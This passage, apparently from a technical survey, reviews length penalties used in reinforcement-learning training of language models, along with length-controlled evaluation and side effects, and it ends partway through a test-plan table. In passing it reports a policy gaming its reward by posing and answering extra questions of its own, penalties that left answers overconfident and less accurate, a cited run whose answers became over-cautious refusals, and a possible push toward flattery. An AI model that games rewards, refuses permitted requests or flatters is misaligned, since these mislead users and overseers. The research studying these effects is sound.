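Additive penalties aren't always harmful. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), an explicit reward for brevity cut answers from about 115 tokens to 17 on a task with a binary answer, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. Most of the reasoning was evidently unnecessary. The paper suggests that the balance between brevity and quality may be harder to find in long-form writing.

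### Target lengths

A target length penalizes answers that are too short as well as too long, so the model can't gain reward by making its answers ever shorter. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested a reward that consisted only of this kind of penalty, with no quality term. To set the target, though, the developer has to know the right length, which differs between prompts.

Some tasks supply it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes models that imitate what real users write, so every prompt comes with a human response of known length. Answers whose length relative to that response falls within a set range pay nothing. Outside the range, the penalty is

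$$\min\{\lambda_{short}\,v_{short} + \lambda_{long}\,v_{long},\ c\}$$

where $v_{short}$ and $v_{long}$ measure how far the answer falls outside the range. The weight on short answers is larger, and the cap $c$ is 0.25 or 0.40 depending on the dataset. The cap keeps a badly mistimed ending from outweighing everything else in the reward.

Where no human response exists, the reference length can come from the group of sampled answers. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the median length of the group's correct answers. Answers at or below the median receive no penalty. If no answer is correct, the target becomes the length of the longest answer, so none is penalized. The method then puts most of the penalty on the reasoning steps that contribute least to the solution. This target adjusts to each prompt but, unlike a human response, doesn't provide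 a lower limit, because the median falls as the policy's answers get shorter.

### Charging only correct answers

If wrong answers earn zero whatever their length, a short wrong answer has no advantage over a long one. A widely used version, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025, appears in Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, as

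$$R' = \mathbf{1}_{correct}\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to that prompt. With $\alpha$ below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one.

That ordering does not guarantee a correct answer a positive advantage. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after the penalty, while the wrong ones receive 0. The 4,000-token answer's reward is below the group's average, so its advantage drops from +1 to −0.17 and training discourages it even though it is correct.

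A short calculation shows when this happens. If $d_i$ is the deduction from one correct answer and $\bar d$ is the average deduction among the correct ones, the group's mean reward is $p(1-\bar d)$. The answer keeps a positive advantage only if

$$d_i < 1 - p + p\,\bar d$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.5 and $\bar d$ is 0.49, so the limit is 0.745. The long solution's deduction of 0.8 exceeds it. Keeping every deduction at or below $1-p$ is enough to prevent the problem, but when seven answers in eight are correct, that allows a deduction of only 0.125. When all the answers are correct and their lengths differ, at least one correct answer must fall below average.

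Li, Chen and colleagues avoid the comparison with wrong answers. Their method, decoupled reward policy optimization (DRPO), raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones in separate terms. Length only affects how the correct answers share their part:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(1-\ell_i/C)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j\ \mathrm{correct}} e^{(1-\ell_j/C)/\lambda}}$$

Here $C$ is the maximum answer length, and a smaller $\lambda$ favours short answers more strongly. With $C$ at 8,000 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the three correct answers in the example get weights of 62%, 33% and 5%. The long one is reinforced only slightly, but it is not penalised.

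On four maths benchmarks, DRPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's mean answer length from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lowered accuracy by 2.6%. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut the length from 2,975 to 1,841 and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. Each baseline is the same algorithm without a length term. DRPO's advantage may depend on the model, since Nohara and colleagues found that DRPO trained unstably on a small base model whose answers to the same prompt varied greatly in length.

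Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ can also exaggerate small length differences on easy prompts, where a policy's correct answers may have nearly the same length. If $s$ is 5 tokens, an answer 10 tokens above the mean gets almost 90% of the maximum penalty. If $s$ is 1,000, it gets about half, the same as an answer of average length. Li, Lou and colleagues tested this penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. AIME 2024 scores stayed at about 41, level with standard GRPO, but scores on the easier MATH500 fell from 87.2 to 76.0 with a weak penalty and 60.5 with a stronger one. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one of the models trained with the penalty wrote a single garbled line and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

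### Scaling the penalty to difficulty

A fixed price per token has the same weakness as a fixed token limit. As *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues, it tends to be too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. The adaptive length penalty (ALP), introduced in 2025, uses the group's success rate to estimate difficulty:

$$R' = \mathbf{1}_{correct} - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(p, \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

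With $\beta$ at 0.0001 and 16 answers per prompt, a 2,000-token answer loses 0.18 points if 90% of those answers are correct and 0.02 points if 10% are correct.

As with DAPO's penalty, GRPO's normalization undoes this scaling when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. In an all-wrong group, training then favours the shortest wrong answer, even though the penalty should be weakest on those prompts. Discarding such groups before applying the penalty prevents this.

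Several training reports from 2026 restrict the penalty further:

- *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) applies it only to successful answers, in groups with a high success rate. The reference length is a chosen percentile of the successful answers' lengths. Deductions start once an answer exceeds that length by a set tolerance, and they level off at a maximum.
- *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), on training models to judge code, penalizes an answer only if its reward is at least 0.9, at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, and the answer is longer than three quarters of those top answers.
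- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the success rate but charges wrong answers in full. Its penalty applies only in a buffer below the maximum length.
- *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and reduces the positive advantages of long correct answers once the success rate is high. A 35-billion-parameter model trained this way had a similar reward curve to one trained without it, and much shorter answers.
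- *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) turns the penalty on only while accuracy on a question is above its own past average, and limits the deduction to 0.9 so that correct answers stay ahead of wrong ones.

Turning the penalty off for part of training can help. *Beyond the Verdict* switches it on in phases, which avoided a late decline in reward seen without length control. In a comparison run with the penalty always on, median length fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, but the success rate also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%.

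Difficulty scaling makes the length penalty largest on prompts with a high success rate, where a deduction also most easily gives a correct answer a negative advantage. This risk may be acceptable on prompts the policy nearly always solves, because discouraging one long solution still leaves many shorter ones.

### Multiplicative penalties and negative rewards

Reward models produce continuous scores, so unlike correctness checks, they give no clear point at which to start penalizing length. Li, Lou and colleagues tried several cut-offs for chat training, applying the penalty only to answers that scored above them. Every version earned less reward than standard GRPO and produced answers shorter than the starting model's. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), published in March 2026, divides the reward by $1 + \alpha\ell/\bar\ell$ and needs no cut-off, because the length penalty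 grows smoothly with the reward.

Division penalizes length only when the reward is positive. It moves any reward closer to zero, which lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. If a 500-token answer and a 1,500-token answer both score −1, an $\alpha$ of 0.33 changes their rewards to −0.86 and −0.67, so the longer answer gets the higher reward.

Negative scores are common, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary. For chat training, Li, Lou and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the result through the logistic function, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. They report these results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

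| | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

GRPO doubled answer length on Arena-Hard, while GR3 left it almost unchanged and scored higher. These scores are not corrected for length, so any bias towards long answers would have favoured GRPO. On a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the length-controlled win rate from 40.1% to 33.9%, while GR3 raised it to 44.1%.

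The penalty strength $\alpha$ behind these results is puzzling, because the paper lists 0.33 for maths and code but only 0.00133 for chat. At 0.00133, an answer twice the group's average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. A penalty this small can matter only when the rewards in a group are almost equal, which could happen if the logistic function mapped most of them to values near 1. The 0.33 used for maths and code may therefore not suit chat.

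On the maths benchmark AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR3 scored 60.1 using 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1 and 11,079 tokens with GRPO. On a coding benchmark, the GR3 model used about 30% fewer tokens than the GRPO model but scored slightly lower, 41.6 against 42.4. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, but they did not test this explanation separately.

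### A length penalty in a corporate model

Tsymboi and colleagues compared several ways to control length while developing their Russian chat model. When they ran GRPO with the reward model's score alone, the policy raised its reward by posing itself extra questions and answering them. Additive penalties and milder multiplicative ones failed to stop this. The version they kept compares an answer's length $L(y)$ with $L_0(x)$, the length of a 235-billion-parameter model's answer to the same prompt:

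$$R' = R\,(1-a), \qquad a = \mathrm{sgn}(R)\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{L(y)/L_0(x) - 0.1}{0.3 - 0.1}\right)$$

The clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. Using the sign of $R$ solves the problem with negative rewards, because a long answer with a negative score now loses more instead of less.

The printed formula does not match its description. The text describes 0.1 and 0.3 as bounds on a length *deviation*, which implies $L(y)/L_0(x) - 1$, but the formula uses the plain ratio. The table compares the two versions for an answer with a reward of 2 and a baseline of 1,000 tokens.

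| Answer length | Reward with the printed formula | Reward with the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2 |
| 300 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,300 | 0 | 0 |

Under the printed formula, any answer longer than 30% of the baseline's length would lose all its positive reward, and training would push answers towards a tenth of that length. The trained model's answers were only 12% shorter than the SFT model's, so the code almost certainly subtracted 1. With that correction, the reward for a 1,200-token answer would drop from −2 to −3.

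The full comparison used an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are win rates against a baseline on a Russian version of Arena-Hard and on the company's own benchmark.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | In-house score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.43 | 1,116 | 52.23 | 221 |
| SFT | 74.92 | 1,388 | 54.81 | 308 |
| DPO | 85.13 | 2,064 | 57.44 | 384 |
| DPO, rebalanced pairs | 85.56 | 2,010 | 57.05 | 375 |
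| GRPO, length penalty | 82.66 | 1,274 | 59.09 | 362 |
| GRPO, length and KL penalties | 86.02 | 1,220 | 58.31 | 320 |

Rebalancing the preference pairs to favour shorter chosen answers removed only 54 of the 676 tokens that DPO had added on Arena-Hard. GRPO with both penalties scored highest on Arena-Hard, and its answers were 41% shorter than DPO's.

Most of the control over length seems to come from the length penalty, since answers were already down to 1,274 tokens before Tsymboi and colleagues raised the KL weight from 0.001 to 0.01. The stronger KL penalty mainly improved the Arena-Hard score, by 3.4 points, while the in-house score fell by 0.8. The comparison has no run with the stronger KL penalty alone, so it can't show whether that would have been enough to control length. The DPO and GRPO runs also differ in both algorithm and reward.

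The same recipe also worked on the 32-billion-parameter model. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 92.45 after SFT to 95.26, while its answers became 5% shorter. On the in-house benchmark, its score rose from 66.0 to 70.7, and its answers grew from 259 tokens to 286.

### Letting quality decide the direction

Every penalty that changes the reward also changes the group's average, so it can alter the advantage of answers it was not meant to affect. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this reverses an update. They applied GR3 to stored groups of answers and compared the advantages before and after. With continuous rewards, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign. When they converted the same rewards to pass or fail, only 0.3% did. Continuous rewards often differ by small amounts within a group, so a small length term can change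 the sign of an advantage.

Their method, published in September 2026, computes advantages from quality alone and adds a bonus afterwards. Only answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers receive it:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{L_{ref} - \ell_i}{L_{ref}},\,0,\,c\right)$$

$L_{ref}$ is the mean length of the answers with positive advantages, and $c$ is 0.5, so the bonus is largest when an answer is half that length. For answers without positive advantages, $h_i$ is zero. An answer's quality therefore determines whether training makes it more or less likely, and its length affects only the size of the change.

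The strength $\lambda_g$ depends on how clearly quality separates the good answers:

$$\lambda_g = s_{all}\left[\beta_{min} + (\beta_{max}-\beta_{min})\left(1 - \frac{s_+}{s_{all}}\right)\right]$$

Here $s_{all}$ is the gap between the group's highest reward and its 25th percentile, and $s_+$ is the reward gap between the best and worst answers with positive advantages. The fraction $s_+/s_{all}$ cannot exceed 1.

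In the earlier group of four answers, the advantages before any division by the standard deviation are +0.35, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.35. With the two bounds at the paper's main setting of 0.3 and 0.6, the bonus raises the 500-token answer's advantage to about +0.45 and leaves the others unchanged. That is now higher than the 900-token answer's advantage because the two rewards were close. If the 500-token answer's reward had been 0.6 instead of 0.8, the bonus would have raised its advantage from +0.10 to only +0.26, below the longer answer's +0.40.

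Weng and colleagues compared the method with GR3 and with GRLC, a penalty from NVIDIA that adds group-relative length terms to the reward. They chose settings that cut length by about a third. The score is the average over three benchmarks, which cover instruction following, dialogue and creative writing.

| Qwen3 4B | Average score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| No length control | 32.0 | 4,207 |
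| GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 |
| Bonus after the advantage | 32.3 | 2,845 |

The new method kept all of the gain from training, while GR3 and GRLC each kept about three quarters of it. The ranking was the same with all three random seeds, and the pattern was similar for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Sign reversals explain only part of the gain that GR3 lost. When Weng and colleagues set the reversed advantages to zero during GR3 training, GR3 kept 87% of the gain instead of 75%. Adapting the penalty strength to each group also mattered. With a fixed strength, the new method kept only 82% of the gain, even though no advantage changed sign.

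### Reasoning that becomes too short

A length penalty can remove padding from answers without harm, but it keeps favoring shorter answers after the padding is gone. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and accuracy among answers to the same problem. The correlation was negative early in training, meaning that shorter answers were more often right, but it weakened as training went on, so there was less reason to shorten answers further. Larger penalties cut length faster but lost more accuracy for each token saved.

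Nohara and colleagues trained many policies on three models, using different length penalties and penalty strengths. Accuracy generally rose with answer length, peaked at an intermediate length, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of a 4-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalized version reached 19.5% with over 12,000. They found the same pattern on coding problems.

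Two tests on one of the models ruled out simpler explanations. Doubling the token limit at test time left the curve unchanged, so truncation did not cause the decline at long lengths. When every run was given the same computing time, the heavily penalized policies still performed poorly, even though they completed more training steps.

The likely cause of the decline is that long answers are less consistent. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. As length increased, the most common answer was correct for a growing share of problems, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped improving. More individual answers also differed from the most common one. A developer who takes a majority vote over many samples may therefore want longer reasoning than one who uses a single answer.

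The length at which accuracy peaks also depends on how hard the problems are. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths benchmarks, two of the three models kept improving up to the greatest length tested. A penalty strength that appears harmless on easy problems can therefore reduce accuracy on hard ones.

### Choosing the strength

Most developers choose the penalty's strength by trial and error. Li, Chen and colleagues tried three values for their method and for each of the penalties they trained themselves, and Nohara and colleagues found that the best value varied with both the method and the model. For an additive penalty, developers can start by deciding how much reward to subtract per 100 tokens and comparing that with the typical reward gap between good and bad answers. In the group of four, B and C differ by 0.5 points, so a penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens is high and 0.025 is tolerable.

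Li, Lou and colleagues offer a way to choose $\alpha$ before the main run. It considers a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length, which should still score at least the group's mean after the penalty:

$$\frac{R_{max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \text{mean}(R')$$

The developer tests several values in a short trial run and keeps the largest one that satisfies the condition in at least 99.9% of groups. The developer must leave out groups in which every answer has the highest reward, because the condition fails in those groups whenever the answers differ in length.

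On maths, this led to a value of 0.33. A value of 1.0 lost much of the accuracy gain, and values below 0.33 made answers longer without a consistent benefit.

The condition is easy to satisfy when rewards are continuous. In the group of four, an $\alpha$ of 1 satisfies it, at 0.45 against a mean of 0.26, but ranks the 0.2 answer above the 0.3 one. Weng and colleagues found the same weakness in training. Every $\alpha$ they tried from 0.1 to 0.6 satisfied the condition, but the share of the quality gain that GR3 kept fell from 94% to 45% over that range.

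Their own method also loses quality at high enough strengths. It kept the full gain when it shortened answers by up to about 32%, but only 74% of the gain at 46%. A developer can find where the losses begin by running the method at three or four strengths and plotting quality against length on held-out prompts, separately for easy and hard ones. These plots won't reveal every side effect, such as growing overconfidence as answers get shorter.

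## Testing whether a length control worked

A length control works if it removes the tokens users don't need and keeps the ones they do. Average length can't show whether it did. Suppose half the prompts need 100-token answers and half need 500-token answers, and a model writes 300 and 700 tokens, for a mean of 500. A control that removes only the padding would shorten the answers to 100 and 500 tokens. A control that pushes every answer towards the same length might shorten them all to 300. The mean is 300 either way, but the second control leaves 200 tokens of padding in the shorter answers and cuts 200 needed tokens from the longer ones.

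A raw win rate doesn't show whether a length control worked either, because a judge that favors long answers will score a model lower for becoming concise. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had a version of GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts normally, concisely, and in as much detail as possible. Against its own normal answers, the concise ones won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones 64.3%, though the instructions differed by only one sentence.

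### Taking length out of the win rate

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{|y_m|-|y_b|}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

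The first term is the overall difference between the two models. In the second, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $\phi$ measures how strongly length is linked to winning. The tanh function flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little. The third term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others.

If both answers have the same length, the second term is zero. The length-controlled win rate is therefore the average of the remaining prediction over all prompts:

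$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 1, a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other terms are zero. The raw win rate would be 68%, and the length-controlled win rate would be 50%.

When Dubois and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, it narrowed the GPT-4 model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07). One GPT-4 version with short answers climbed 20 places, and several open models with long answers fell eight places.

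The correction is meant to remove the effect of the judge's length preference, but the regression has no information about whether a short answer left something out. If a length penalty makes a model skip a needed step in some answers, those answers will be shorter and lose more often. The regression can attribute part of those losses to length, and setting the length term to zero then adds the lost points back to the model's score.

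In an extreme case, Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Regularization that shrinks the length coefficient lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

A developer testing a length penalty should report both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. If the raw rate falls and the length-controlled rate holds, the judge may prefer longer answers, or the shorter answers may leave out content. Reading some of the short answers that lost would help show which happened.

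### Matching answers by length

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Points gained by truncating bad answers | Variation when the prompt asks for brevity or detail | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
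|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Balancing is easy to game, probably because the few good answers left at full length can dominate one of the two groups and so count for almost half the score.

Stricter matching keeps only the prompts where both models wrote about the same amount, much as Singhal and colleagues compared rewards within length bins. This does not require assuming a shape for the length effect. But it discards the prompts where the control changed length most, which are the ones most likely to show harm from the control.

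### Asking for a specific length

Another approach is to state the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests don't imply a particular length, so no correction can recover the right length. Its version of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to 802 of the prompts. Each limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is also the baseline for comparison. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise a judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

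Strong models of early 2024 often exceeded the length limit. GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49% of prompts, Claude 3 Opus on 37% and Llama 3 70B Instruct on 10%. Llama had a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo, 38.5% to 29.2%. However, dividing each win rate by the share of answers within the limit gives about 58% for GPT-4 Turbo and 43% for Llama. GPT-4 Turbo lost mainly because it exceeded the limit, so tests should report the violation rate and the quality of compliant answers separately.

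The same paper uses length limits to create training data. If the preferred answer in a pair is the longer one, adding a limit between the two lengths to the request makes the shorter answer the preferred one. The model then learns that the right length depends on the request.

This kind of test shows whether a model can be brief when asked, but a model could obey every limit and still pad its answers when the prompt gives none. Because the test sets only a maximum, it also can't show whether a length penalty has left a model unable to write long answers. Newer tests cover a wider range of lengths. *LARFT* (2026) evaluates models on three benchmarks with targets of up to 4,000 words, and one of the benchmarks scores length and quality separately.

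### How judges treat length now

Recent measurements of judges' length bias conflict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of real answers with human verdicts. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice, and every correlation was below 0.011.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same judges on 50 artificial pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer version than the shorter one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column gives the same measure of preference for markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content.

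| Judge | Correlation with length on real answers | Preference for the expanded version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The artificial pairs are better evidence of bias, because real answers differ in much more than length. If the longer answers on MT-Bench were slightly worse, a judge that favoured length could still show no correlation. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions. However, 50 pairs give a standard error of up to 0.14, so the figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no bias.

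All five judges usually preferred the longer answer when its extra length was useful. They chose a complete answer over a truncated copy of it 88% to 100% of the time.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges, though both effects were small for GPT-4o. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A model that writes shorter answers but adds more bullet points could therefore win more often because of its formatting rather than its quality, and a length correction wouldn't remove that gain.

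Judges that handle images may be more susceptible to length. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that longer versions with the same meaning swayed these judges more than the order of the answers did.

All five judges in the table date from 2024 or 2025, so developers who use a newer one should test it themselves. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. The same measure works for reward models. It would be 47.5 points for the ordinary reward model in the *ODIN* experiment and 37.0 for the corrected one.

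### A penalty that shortened answers and made them less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects of a length penalty that shortens answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a learned reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then gave the trained models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 1,000 open trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model wrote an answer and stated the probability that it was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

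| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. At a penalty strength of 8, all the changes in the last three rows were statistically significant. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

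A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty harmless. Choosing a letter takes very little text, so multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how the penalty affects answers the model has to produce itself.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a correction for one bias redirects training towards another. They argue that reward models already tend to score confident answers above cautious ones, and that a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop words of caution because those words add tokens. They did not directly test whether the trained policy had come to rely more on confident wording.

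Between the runs with no penalty and those with a penalty of 8, confidence rose by 4 points while open-question accuracy fell by 15. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore came from wrong answers rather than from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalized model refused more questions, which would also lower accuracy, though they think this unlikely.

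Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the 256-token limit during training left little room for growth. A penalty of 4 brought them back close to their original length, with side effects at or near the edge of statistical significance. The stronger penalty, 8, made answers 11% shorter than the starting model's and caused clear harm.

Four seeds and an unpenalized comparison make it unlikely that the result was a fluke. But the experiment used only one 3-billion-parameter model, one set of prompts and one reward model, so it can't show how often length penalties have this effect or whether it occurs in larger models. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for open-question accuracy at the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

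Length penalties may have other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that ran PPO with a fixed length penalty on three other models. Win rates still declined late in training, and the answers became over-cautious refusals. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. But in their own training runs, they found no significant change in how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it.

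### Why a fixed test set misses side effects

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on stored answers that other models wrote. They check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still scores the better answer in each pair higher. Training then shifts the policy towards the answers that the corrected reward model scores highest. How common those answers become depends partly on how often the starting model already wrote them, which researchers can't learn from other models' answers.

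Suppose a corrected reward model scores a short, confident mistake 0.5 points above a careful correct answer. With a KL weight of 0.5, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of the mistake by about 2.7. A starting model that made such mistakes 1% of the time would make them 2.7% of the time after training, while one that made them 30% of the time would make them 54% of the time. The reward model's score on the stored answers is the same in both cases.

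Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction, test set and measure of true quality, and differ only in the starting model. Any score that depends only on the stored answers is the same in all four, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. Yet after training, one case is a clean success, one is an improvement with a side effect, one is a harmful substitution, and in the last the correction lowers quality without changing any other unwanted feature.

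The trained model's own answers contain whatever behaviour training has encouraged, so they can separate these outcomes. The test compares a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward:

| Change in true quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Same | No useful effect | Substitution without a loss of quality |
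| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In practice, developers have to estimate true quality from measures such as factual accuracy, and they can detect only the side effects they measure. Averages can also hide changes, for example if some answers become more confident and others less. Length-controlled AlpacaEval evaluates the trained model's own answers, but it reports only a win rate, which isn't enough to tell the two columns apart.

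Fixed test sets are still useful for screening reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with quality after best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 after PPO. They recommend following such tests with best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, using at least two starting models.

They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training, most of them aimed at length. None reported enough evidence to rule out substitution:

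- Five had at least one setting in which quality fell. For two of these, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve reported better results from trained or selected answers, but did not measure enough other features.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers, or did not measure it.

The review doesn't show that most of these methods failed, because evidence about side effects is sometimes missing and some of the reported losses were small or came from single runs. Its most useful finding is probably that none of the papers measured how confident the trained model's answers were.

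### Short answers that are hard to read

Token counts don't measure how much effort an answer takes to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, analysed chats, coding sessions and essays from nine frontier and near-frontier models and five smaller ones. They counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, including rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), strings of three or more nouns, and clauses that leave out an optional "that".

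Each sentence was machine-translated into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but replaces the wording. Most of the features became less common, so simpler wording had been available. Translation tends to make any text more conventional, which could explain part of the drop. But rare word combinations declined little or not at all for the small Llama models, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the result.

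All nine larger models also used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. Both comparisons use essays by American school students, because Clark and colleagues had no human figures for these features in chat or coding. They also didn't ask anyone to read the models' text, so they measured difficulty only through features associated with it.

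To explain the effects, they propose that training with automatic checks rewards correct answers whether or not people can follow them, and that pressure to save tokens then favours dense wording. They could not observe how the nine models were trained. In one family of open models, most of the effects grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model. This fits the idea that later training matters, but it doesn't show that length pressure is the cause.

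To test whether a length penalty could have such an effect, they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Many of the sentences had two correct versions, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". At a KL weight of 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token multiplies the odds of the version without "that" by 1.3 in the exact solution, and a penalty of 0.1 multiplies them by 12.

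Without a KL term, every penalty tested led the model to omit "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on, whereas people vary their choice with the context. With the KL term, the shift was more gradual. The omission also spread to other constructions with an optional "that". It spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the KL term.

A length penalty can therefore make a small model's grammar denser on a narrow task. We still don't know whether a length penalty caused the style of the frontier models. Progress doesn't inevitably make wording denser, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 measures.

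### A compact test plan

A useful test compares three models on the same held-out prompts: the starting model, a model trained without the length control, and one trained with it. The second model is needed to separate the control's effects from those of the rest of training.

| Measure | How to test it | Warning sign |
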